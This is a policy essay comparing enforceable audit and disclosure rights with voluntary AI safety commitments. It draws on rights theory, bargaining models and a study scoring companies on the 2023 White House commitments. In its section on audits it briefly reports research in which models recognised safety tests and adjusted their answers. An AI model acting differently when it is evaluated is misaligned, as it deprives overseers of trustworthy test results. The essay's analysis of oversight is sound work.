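# Enforceable audit rights for affected parties and voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

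## Promises, legal duties and claims that a person can enforce

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often publicly promise safety measures, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, letting outside experts examine it, or publishing the test results. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which no court or agency can directly order the company to keep. A different approach gives legal rights to affected parties, meaning the people and organisations that an AI system harms, makes decisions about or puts at risk, whether or not they are customers. An audit right lets them have someone outside the company's control examine the system or the company's practices, and a disclosure right lets them obtain specified information or documents.

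Whether such rights protect people better than promises do is partly a factual question about how companies and courts behave. It also depends on what a right is, and legal theorists and philosophers did most of the work on that question long before AI became a concern.

### One promise in four legal forms

Suppose a developer says that outside experts will test its next model before release. That statement can have any of four legal standings.

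| Arrangement | Who can demand the test | Who can release the developer from it | What follows if no test takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, as a matter of law | The developer itself | Criticism, lost trust, perhaps lost business |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | That other party | Damages, sometimes a court order to perform |
| Duty owed to the state | A public authority, such as an attorney general | In practice the same authority, by not acting | A fine or an order, often with nothing for the people harmed |
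| Enforceable claim | The affected party | The affected party | A court order, or compensation paid to that party |

A developer can replace its voluntary commitment with a new policy and be in full compliance the next day. If the old statement misled consumers, a public authority may be able to punish the deception, but that penalty does not get the model tested.

A contract protects the parties who signed it. A bank that buys access to a developer's AI model on condition of an outside test can sue if the test does not happen, but it can also accept a discount and drop the claim. Someone whom the model later harms has no say in that deal. Contract law has a partial exception for third-party beneficiaries. For example, the person named in a life insurance policy can collect the money even though the insurer made no promise to her. A developer and a bank could name affected people as beneficiaries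 of their contract in the same way, but both would have to agree to do so.

When a legislature makes the test compulsory, the developer can no longer avoid it through a private agreement. But an attorney general with a small staff or other priorities may not act on a breach, and a person harmed by the untested model can then do little more than complain. A legislature can give that person an enforceable claim by adding a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute. The same law can provide for enforcement by both the attorney general and injured people.

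### Claims, duties and powers

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed the standard analysis of these differences in 1913. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several distinct relations. He sorted these relations into pairs, with each pair describing one relation between two people from each person's side.

- A *claim*, which is a right in the strict sense, pairs with a *duty*. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to X to stay off.
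- A *privilege* is the absence of a duty, and it pairs with the absence of a claim in the other person.
- A *power* is the ability to change a legal relation by one's own choice. The person at the other end has a *liability*, which means only that the change can happen to him.
- An *immunity* is freedom from someone else's power, and the other person has a corresponding *disability*.

In these terms, a developer with a voluntary commitment has the privilege of skipping the test, and nobody has a claim that it run the test. An affected party with an enforceable claim also has the power to sue on it or waive it, and an immunity, because the developer cannot cancel the duty by rewriting its own policy. The claim and the power to enforce it can belong to different parties. For example, a statute may require the test for the public's benefit but leave all enforcement powers with the attorney general.

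Hohfeld illustrated the difference between a privilege and a claim with a shrimp salad. Its owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree not to interfere. He has a privilege to eat the salad, but no claim against the owners if they hold on to the dish. Outside testers of AI models can be in the same position. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that it does so entirely at the developers' discretion. Developers can withdraw access at any time, and the Institute cannot compel disclosure or block a release.

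### A world of kindness without claims

Hohfeld's scheme identifies claims but does not explain why anyone should want one. To address that question, Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, asked readers to imagine Nowheresville, a world much like our own, with as much benevolence and compassion as possible, but where nobody has rights. He then reintroduced ordinary institutions one at a time to see how far they could function without rights.

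Feinberg's Nowheresville, an imagined society whose members have no rights against one another, can still have laws, a sense of what people deserve, promises and contracts. Drivers there stop at red lights because the law requires it, but they owe their obedience to the law and not to each other, so after a collision neither driver has a grievance against the other. A master may reward a servant for excellent work, and the servant will be grateful, but he has no ground for complaint if no reward comes. People can make promises and contracts, but they owe every resulting obligation to God or to a sovereign, who holds a monopoly of rights. Feinberg compared this to a small boy who has kicked his brother and will gladly apologise to his father, but is reluctant to apologise to his brother because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong.

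On Feinberg's account, Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can point out that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can demand it or release Smith from the debt. Feinberg thought that being able to make such demands lets people "look others in the eye", and that self-respect depends on it.

Two of the four arrangements for testing a model could exist in Nowheresville, Joel Feinberg's imagined society where people have no claims against one another. The first is the voluntary commitment, a kindness for which the public may be grateful. The second is the duty owed to the state, which works like Nowheresville's traffic law. A developer that skips a compulsory test wrongs the authorities, but a person hurt by the untested model has no standing against the developer, just as a driver there has none against someone who breaks the traffic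 law and hits them.

Feinberg's link between claiming and self-respect is open to doubt. In *Claims and self-respect*, a set of Pomona College class notes on the article, the instructor suggests that the ability to criticise might be enough for self-respect. People who have no rights against AI developers do criticise them, and probably keep their self-respect. But a critic cannot make the test happen, and the objection does not affect that part of Feinberg's point.

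### Dependence on goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason for wanting more than goodwill. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) restates a view that he traces to the Roman republic. One agent dominates another when it has an unchecked power to interfere in the other's choices, even if it never uses that power. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to, so the worker speaks freely only because the employer is willing.

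Pettit also uses the example of Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021), an imagined lunch conversation between Pettit and a student, gives the details. Nineteenth-century law gives Torvald great power over his wife, but he dotes on her and refuses her almost nothing except macaroons. If he turned against her, she could no longer do as she likes. On this view she is unfree even while he is kind, and only a change in the law or in some other check on his power would make her free.

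Pettit says that corporations can dominate others, including consumers. His theory has limits. He holds that domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others or managing one's own affairs. He also concedes that law is not always needed to defend these liberties, because social norms or the prospect of losing other people's esteem may manifestly be enough to restrain the powerful. A developer could say that concern for its reputation restrains it in this way, but for that restraint to be manifest, the people at risk would have to be able to see that it works.

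The philosopher Niko Kolodny has objected that the theory makes domination inescapable, since some group of people could always band together and interfere with anyone. Pettit replies that a group that might form is different from an agent that already exists and has the capacity to interfere. A company with a model in use is already such an agent. It is harder to say whether what the company does counts as interference, which for Pettit means knowingly removing, replacing or misrepresenting someone's options. An employer that rejects applicants by software fits this definition well enough, but a developer whose untested model helps a stranger commit fraud fits it less well. Pettit does, however, want law to check the power to act with "negligent indifference" to others' interests.

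In an April 2026 paper, Tony Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of advanced AI, applies Pettit's test to AI. He assessed six governance arrangements against six questions from political theory, rating each arrangement strong, adequate, strained or failing on each question. The question on non-domination was whether affected parties keep the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, received the worst ratings. Rost rated them failing on non-domination, legitimacy, accountability and institutional resilience, and strained on the other two questions, which concerned outside correction of the systems and the proper level of authority. He argues that companies revise their commitments alone and that affected people have no channel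 for contesting the changes.

Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments. He also notes that the commitments combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, so his sample cannot show which of the two causes the failures. Neither caveat matters much for non-domination, because that rating nearly follows from the definitions. "Failing" means that affected parties have no effective channel, and a voluntary commitment by its nature provides none. The ratings of the other arrangements are more informative. No arrangement was rated "strong" on non-domination. The European Union's AI Act, which contains a right to an explanation, was rated only "strained". American regulation of medical devices received the highest rating, "adequate". There, a public agency enforces the rules, and patients can refuse a treatment or ask another doctor. This is some evidence that a duty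 owed to the state, combined with a real option to refuse or go elsewhere, can protect people better than a personal right that exists mainly on paper.

### Rights that nobody can afford to use

A legal right can be worth less to a person than a voluntary promise. In a hypothetical case, an applicant loses a job worth $10,000 to her because an employer used untested hiring software, and proving this in court would cost her $15,000. Her claim is valid, but she would lose money by pursuing it. She would be better off with a developer that had no legal duty to test its software but kept its promise to do so nine times in ten.

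None of the theorists of rights denies this. Feinberg accepted that a person may have a valid claim but not pursue it because the legal system is broken or corrupt. For Pettit, freedom requires legal protection, recourse and, where people need them, resources. On Rost's scale, a channel that exists formally but has serious barriers of information, money or procedure is rated "strained", one step above having no channel.

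But a developer can be well disposed towards the applicant and also owe her a duty, so the comparison counts against rights only where they displace goodwill, or where lawmakers pass a right and consider the problem solved. She could also learn the nine-in-ten figure only afterwards. Rost notes that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, which suggests that goodwill is least reliable when competition is fiercest. A legislature, by contrast, can change the $15,000 figure by letting applicants sue together, making the losing side pay the costs, or allowing an organisation to bring the case. Even a claim too expensive to take to trial may alter what a company offers in negotiation.

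### Looking at the system and looking at the papers

A disclosure right covers only what the company already knows and has written down, while an audit right can produce facts that nobody had, because the examiner runs new tests. If a developer never checked whether its hiring model rejects older applicants more often, a demand for documents will produce no answer, but an auditor with access to the model could find out.

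Either right may be enough where secrecy is the only obstacle. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost observes that anyone with statistical training could assess it if trade-secret protection did not prevent them. With the newest models, even an auditor with full access may be unable to say how a model will behave in use. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and Rost cites research in which models recognised safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjusted their answers.

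Disclosure rights that depend on a request have their own weakness, because the company has no duty to answer until someone asks. An innkeeper's duty to a traveller works the same way in Hohfeld's analysis: it arises only when the traveller asks for a room and offers to pay. Someone who does not know that an AI system had a part in a decision will not ask, so the company never owes her an answer.

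### Who the affected parties are

*Decision subjects* are people a system helps someone else make decisions about, such as job applicants or defendants awaiting sentencing. They usually have no contract with the developer, because the employer or court bought the software. According to Rost, defendants scored by COMPAS could not inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs except through an ordinary appeal.

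*Users* have a contract, generally on terms that the developer wrote, and they can stop using the product. *Third-party victims* have no contract and no product to stop using. A firm whose computers are hacked by an AI agent, or a pensioner deceived by a fraudster using a cloned voice, may never have dealt with the developer and learns of the risk by being harmed. *Rights holders*, such as writers whose books went into a model's training data, may already have a claim under copyright law. They tend to lack proof of what the developer copied, so disclosure matters more to them than an audit of how the model behaves.

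*The public at large* bears risks that have not yet fallen on anyone in particular. Feinberg saw no paradox in one person owing a duty to hundreds of millions of others, and a single outside test would fulfil a developer's duty to all of them. Releasing the developer from that duty is harder, because if every member of the public held a separate claim to the test, no one could waive it for the rest. A developer with a good reason for delay would have nobody to ask for permission. A legislature can instead give the claim to a public authority, or to organisations it recognises as acting for the public, and whoever holds the claim may then release the developer.

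## How an enforceable claim changes the bargain

Most people with a good legal claim negotiate instead of going to trial, and the terms they get depend on what both sides expect a court to do if the talks fail. A claim against an AI developer can therefore change what the developer does even if no judge rules on it. Anthropic, for example, settled a copyright suit by book authors before trial.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

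The standard account of such negotiations comes from divorce law. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, noted that probably fewer than one in ten American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. The other couples settled money and custody themselves, and judges usually approved the result. The law still influenced those private deals, because it determined what each spouse would get without one. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this expected court outcome a set of "bargaining chips".

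They illustrated the idea with an imaginary rule under which every mother gets full custody and every father gets two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that was worse for them than going to court. But a father who wanted more time with his children could offer money for it, and a mother who found full custody a burden might accept less money in return for sharing custody.

Each side's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. *Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982) applies the same reasoning to pretrial negotiations, treating a trial as a breakdown of bargaining. A better disagreement point can help people who never fall back on it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law: Divorce Laws and Family Distress*, a later paper on American divorce reforms, argues that a right to divorce without the other spouse's consent gives an abused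 spouse more bargaining power, which could stop the abuse even in marriages that continue.

Mnookin and Kornhauser listed four influences on a settlement besides the legal rules: what the parties want, how they feel about an uncertain verdict, how well each can bear the costs of the dispute, and how much they bluff. They also warned that no existing theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions of how a change in the rules would change settlements.

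### A worked example

To isolate the effect of a claim, suppose that an AI system exposes a group of people to an expected loss of $10 million. A safeguard that costs the developer $4 million would prevent the whole loss. Installing it makes the developer and the group better off by $6 million in total, and they split any such gain equally.

If the group has no claim and talks fail, the developer loses nothing and the group loses 10. If they instead reach a deal and split the gain from it equally, the group pays the developer 7, of which 4 covers the safeguard and 3 is profit. A group that cannot organise or raise the money gets no safeguard and bears the loss.

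Suppose the group now has a claim for its full loss that succeeds half the time, and a lawsuit costs each side 1. If talks fail, the developer expects to pay 5 in damages and 1 in costs. The group loses 10, expects to recover 5 and pays 1 in costs. Each side's disagreement point is therefore −6, for a total of −12. A deal costs them only the 4 for the safeguard, which saves 8. They split the saving equally, so each ends up with −2. The developer installs the safeguard and the group pays it 2.

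An audit right could give the group better evidence. If the audit raises the group's chance of winning to 0.8, the developer's disagreement point falls to −9 and the group's rises to −3. The developer now installs the safeguard and also pays the group 1.

| Group's legal position | If talks fail: developer, group | After a deal: developer, group | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0, −10 | +3, −7 | Group pays 7 |
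| Claim that succeeds half the time | −6, −6 | −2, −2 | Group pays 2 |
| Claim plus audit right, success rate 0.8 | −9, −3 | −5, +1 | Developer pays 1 |

The developer installs the safeguard in all three negotiations, so here the claim only affects who pays for it. If the group's chance of winning is *q*, and *q* is high enough to make suing worthwhile, the group pays 7 − 10*q*. If that amount is negative, the developer pays. The audit right is worth 3 to the group even though nobody has gone to court. Information about the odds is also valuable, because a developer that convinces the group that its chance is 0.3 instead of 0.5 can charge it 4 instead of 2.

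Often the two sides cannot negotiate, because a developer cannot make a deal with thousands of strangers before anyone knows which of them its system will harm. Whether the safeguard exists then depends on the claim. The group can credibly threaten to sue only if its expected damages exceed its costs of 1, which requires a chance of winning above 0.1. The developer installs the safeguard unprompted only if its expected damages and legal costs together exceed 4, which requires the group's chance of winning to be above 0.3.

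Between those two figures, the group sues but the developer still doesn't install the safeguard. If the chance is 0.2, for example, lawsuits cost the developer 3 and leave the group with a loss of 9, so together they lose three times the price of the safeguard. An audit right that raised the chance to 0.4 would make the developer install the safeguard.

### When a claim shifts little

The example treats the group as a single claimant. If the $10 million loss falls on 100,000 people, each loses $100, and the threat to sue disappears unless they can sue together or through an organisation.

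Legal costs also matter more when the two sides are unequal. Mnookin and Kornhauser observed that the party better able to bear the costs has an advantage, and one side can substantially increase the other's costs. Suppose the developer's lawyers raise the group's costs from 1 to 4 while its chance of winning stays at one half. The price the group pays for the safeguard rises from 2 to 3.5. If the group's costs exceed 5, it would expect to lose money by suing, and the price returns to 7.

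An uncertain verdict also weakens a cautious party's bargaining position. Mnookin and Kornhauser compared a guaranteed half share of a child's time with a coin toss for full custody. A parent who fears losing everything will accept less than half to avoid the toss. Someone disabled by a faulty AI system, with a single claim and no other income, has the same reason to accept a low settlement, whereas a large company can average its wins and losses over many cases.

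That difference is central to the legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (1974), which divides the parties to lawsuits into "one-shotters", who rarely deal with the legal system and tend to have few resources, and "repeat players", who use it regularly. A repeat player can take future cases into account. If a developer expects a hundred claims of 10, it may have 1,000 at stake in the first ruling, while the first claimant has only 10. The developer can settle the cases most likely to produce a bad precedent and fight the others. Galanter's explanation is structural, so it does not require biased judges, as *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?* (Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay, 1999) points out.

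Galanter also asked whether people with few resources could gain by acting together. Unions, consumer organisations and authors' associations can be repeat players. They can build expertise, choose strong cases and tell members that they have a claim. Telling members this may matter a good deal. *The elusive shadow of the law*, which analysed interviews with a small sample of divorced people, proposed that the law's influence on a negotiation depends partly on how claimants use lawyers and information networks.

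Some harms are poorly suited to lawsuits, however well the claimants organise. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability, which makes injurers pay after the event, with regulation, which sets requirements in advance. He named four considerations in choosing between them: whether the public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for all the harm they do, whether injurers might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

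An injurer's inability to pay matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the expected loss of 10 comes from a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, and the developer's assets are worth 200. Even if the developer is certain to lose in court, its expected damages are only 2, because it cannot pay more than 200. With expected legal costs of 1, its expected total cost is 3, so it will not spend 4 on the safeguard. An audit right cannot solve this, because the obstacle is the developer's limited assets rather than a lack of proof.

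A developer may avoid a lawsuit when harm is diffuse or slow to appear, or when victims cannot trace it to one company's model. Damages also cannot undo irreversible harm such as a death, though the prospect of paying them may deter a developer beforehand. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

But regulators have their own weaknesses, above all a lack of information. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation achieves the right reduction in risk alone, and that using both is generally better. Developers usually know more than any agency about their newest models, which favours liability, but they could cause more harm than they can pay for, which favours rules set in advance.

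### Giving outsiders a regulator's powers

Rules set in advance depend on an agency that enforces them, and companies can win that agency over. Ayres and Braithwaite analysed this risk in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), using a pollution control example from the political scientist John Scholz. The agency wants to remove sulphur from the air and the firm wants to keep its costs down.

| | Agency overlooks technical breaches | Agency enforces every rule |
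|---|---|---|
| **Firm pursues the aim of the law** | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades the law** | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the agency and the firm each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The result is 75 tons and a bill of $3 million, which is worse for both than mutual cooperation. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can reward cooperation with leniency and answer evasion with strict enforcement. But the long relationships that make this possible also give the firm time to befriend or bribe officials.

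Ayres and Braithwaite modelled this "capture" as the agency's officials coming to give some weight to the firm's profits as well as to the public's interest. If removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public, an agency that gives more than one third of the total weight to the firm's costs will prefer to leave evasion unpunished. Some sympathy for the firm can be useful, because it discourages officials from demanding expensive equipment after the firm has cut its pollution by cheaper means. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep that benefit and still have someone punish evasion.

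Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, *tripartism*, makes a public interest group the third party in regulation, alongside the agency and the firm. The group gets all the information the agency has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue or prosecute as the agency. In a unionised workplace, for example, elected safety representatives would accompany the government inspector, receive the inspection report, and bring an enforcement action themselves if they thought the inspector had wrongly failed to act. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that recent reforms in most Australian states had largely followed this pattern. Brands and unions later used a contract to give unions a role in enforcing factory safety in Bangladesh.

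In AI, a consumer organisation or a union could receive the test results that developers give to a public authority, and sue if the authority does not act. But the group would gain little where the authority itself depends on developers' permission, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

The firm can also try to capture the public interest group. Anyone appointed to watch the group would need watching as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position contestable. Under their proposal, rival groups compete for the seat, candidates compete to represent the group, and many organisations can see what it agreed to. That openness is harder to arrange for AI because a full test report may show how to misuse the model.

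*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, argues that it underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving them regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical" in an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991). They also accepted that legal rights alone do not help a weak party, and wanted the state to pay for technical and legal advice for groups without resources of their own.

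### The case for commitments

A good argument for relying on voluntary commitments is that little is known about a new technology, and lawmakers who require precautions before they understand its risks may slow down useful work for no benefit. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explores this argument with a mathematical model of a race between developers.

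Han and colleagues modelled a race in which two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that skipped precautions loses everything with probability *p*. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would become common in a population of 100 developers, where each tends to copy those that earn more.

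With *s* = 1.5, two careless developers earn the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They do better than the careful pair if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which happens when the risk *p* is below one third (in general, below 1 − 1/*s*). Between that threshold and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78% here, two careful developers would do better, but carelessness still spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize. Above 78%, the risk is high enough for caution to spread by itself.

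A regulator that punishes all carelessness helps when the risk is in the middle range, but in low-risk races it can suppress faster work that would have benefited both developers. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and the risk often becomes clear only after many people have adopted the technology.

Han and colleagues therefore let the developers decide whether to make a mutual commitment to take precautions. The commitment holds only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it faces punishment. One that openly declines goes unpunished, but rivals who would have committed then skip precautions as well, so it cannot exploit them. In low-risk races, developers that decline come to dominate. In much of the middle range of risk, developers that commit, keep the commitment and punish those that break it dominate instead, so the regulator does not have to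 estimate the risk.

This result depends on the sanction slowing the cheat down. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, leaving the punisher faster. In another, punishing cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, and some cheats survive in the population. Han and colleagues also tested punishment by an outside institution, and a sanction half as large gave weaker results in the middle range. Without a sanction, a cheat would keep its full speed against a rival that had slowed down because it relied on the cheat's promise.

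Developers in the model therefore choose whether to make a "voluntary" commitment, but they are bound by it once they do. Han and colleagues call these commitments binding agreements and suggest legal contracts to enforce them. A developer that can rewrite its own safety policy without penalty is not bound in this way, and the model gives no reason to expect it to keep its promise when a rival is ahead.

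The model also includes only the developers' payoffs. At a risk of 30%, two careless developers earn 5% more per round than two careful ones, so in the model, carelessness is the better collective outcome. If each disaster also harms outsiders, their average loss over the length of a careful race is 0.45 times that harm, because careless races finish 1.5 times as fast and 30% of them end in disaster. This loss exceeds the developers' 5% gain once the harm from a disaster is more than one ninth of the prize.

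Compensation claims take those losses into account, and they too can work without a regulator estimating the risk in advance. Suppose the safeguard in the earlier example still costs 4 but would prevent an expected loss of only 2. Even a developer certain to lose in court would face a bill of just 3, including legal costs, so it would skip the safeguard and compensate the people it harmed. If the law instead gave those people a right to a court order requiring the safeguard, the developer would have to install it or pay them to waive that right.

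## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on in September, and Apple in July 2024. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them, and the White House set up no system to monitor them.

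### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a three-page document, contains the full text. In outline, the companies promised to:

1. test their models through internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do something harmful;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model consists of after training, from theft and leaks;
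4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they should be used for;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called them a "bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order.

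The promises about particular models covered less than the list suggests. In July they applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 would not have had to test any of them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model.

Some of the promises are easier to check than others. Under the fourth, companies can "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anyone can read a programme's rules to see whether they mention AI. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to "advancing privacy, protecting children" and several similar aims. Almost any large technology company could point to something it does for children's safety, and no outsider could show that it had done too little.

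Even the bug bounty promise leaves room for weak compliance. Transformer's article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) from their programmes. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that a programme with many such exclusions still arguably met the commitment.

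### Scoring sixteen companies

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. They looked for evidence only in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, not in press reports, leaks or outside analyses.

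Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments and in how they applied to each company.

One of the 30 indicators covers the promise to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme. A company scored 1 if it had expanded its programme to cover them, for example by adding parts of its main model or new types of flaw. Adobe scored 1 because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce had cited its programme as evidence that it was keeping the commitment, but it scored 0 because it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

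A second indicator under the same commitment is whether the company has set up a separate bounty, contest or prize for flaws in its AI. Adobe had not, so it received 50% for the commitment as a whole. But the White House text joins the two options with "or", so Adobe did all it had promised by doing one of them.

This affects one of the study's main findings, an average score of 34% on third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues gave eight of the 16 companies zero and five companies 50% for doing one of the two things. If either is enough, as the commitment's text says, eight companies kept the promise and the average is 50%. That is still a poor result, because a bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it, so companies have little reason to keep one secret.

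### The results

Wang and colleagues found public evidence for an average of 52% of the indicators per company. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off date.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none received full marks. These figures give Palantir a zero, but the study's detailed table gives it 100% because the company does not appear to develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

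Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, but most companies received those points automatically because their main models don't produce audio or images. The seven companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them promote their products. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

Eight of the 16 companies received the point for external red-teaming, the outside testing used as an example earlier. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got it for taking part in one public event, the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. That is much less than the commitment, which was to have a detailed testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for every major release of a new model covered by the commitment. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks the commitment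 listed, including a model's ability to copy itself.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Extra time is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Inflection's score supports their explanation, since the company signed in July but scored 37%, close to the September average. The other six July signatories had the six highest scores in the study, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models.

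### When silence counts as failure

A company scored 0 if it broke a promise or if it kept the promise but published nothing about it, so the 52% average doesn't estimate how often companies kept their promises. For example, a company might have had excellent protection for its model weights but scored 0 because it didn't want to reveal its defences to potential thieves.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They respond mainly that companies made these promises publicly, have often said they support transparency, and could raise their scores by publishing more. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably reveal more without making theft easier.

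This is a good argument for expecting companies to disclose more, but it doesn't show that a silent company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues could have made a stronger argument about red-teaming, because companies also promised in the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures publicly. A company that tested a covered model and published nothing about its procedures broke that part of the commitment.

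The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for its bug bounty, citing the company's 2023 announcement of the programme, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though they note that encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

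Yes-or-no scores are also a poor measure of quality. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on its report on o1, its main model at the end of 2024, and its launch of a network of experts to help assess risks. According to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, OpenAI had rushed internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Transformer that outsiders often don't know what companies test for or what they find.

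The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company with a high score may have planned to do the same testing anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently as a result. A disclosure right would let outsiders obtain that information from companies that prefer not to publish it.

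### What happened in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary commitments in polluting industries for much longer. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. The industry had a poor reputation at the time, particularly after the deadly 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such programmes are fragile. A company that signs up and does nothing saves money, but if self-regulation fails, the whole industry often shares the damage to its reputation. These programmes may also attract the worst polluters, since they gain most from association with cleaner companies.

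Supporters of Responsible Care expected it to make environmental improvement normal among its members. Critics expected companies to accept the good publicity without doing the work, because the programme had no explicit sanctions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested both predictions. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. However, companies chose whether to join, so the results may partly reflect which kinds of companies joined.

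The industry later changed the programme. One of its representatives said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives his research with Lenox some credit for the reform. He writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that they need clear and impartial checks on compliance. The White House commitments had some of this pressure in 2023, when officials were promising an executive order and legislation, but they had no such checks.

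Promises may also work best for companies that already have good compliance records. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied a programme in which industrial plants promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that plants that joined had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution on average, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects at plants with clean compliance records, but none at plants with worse records.

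Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a commitment to self-regulate leads to real improvement. Plants with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of an organisation's existing motivation to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

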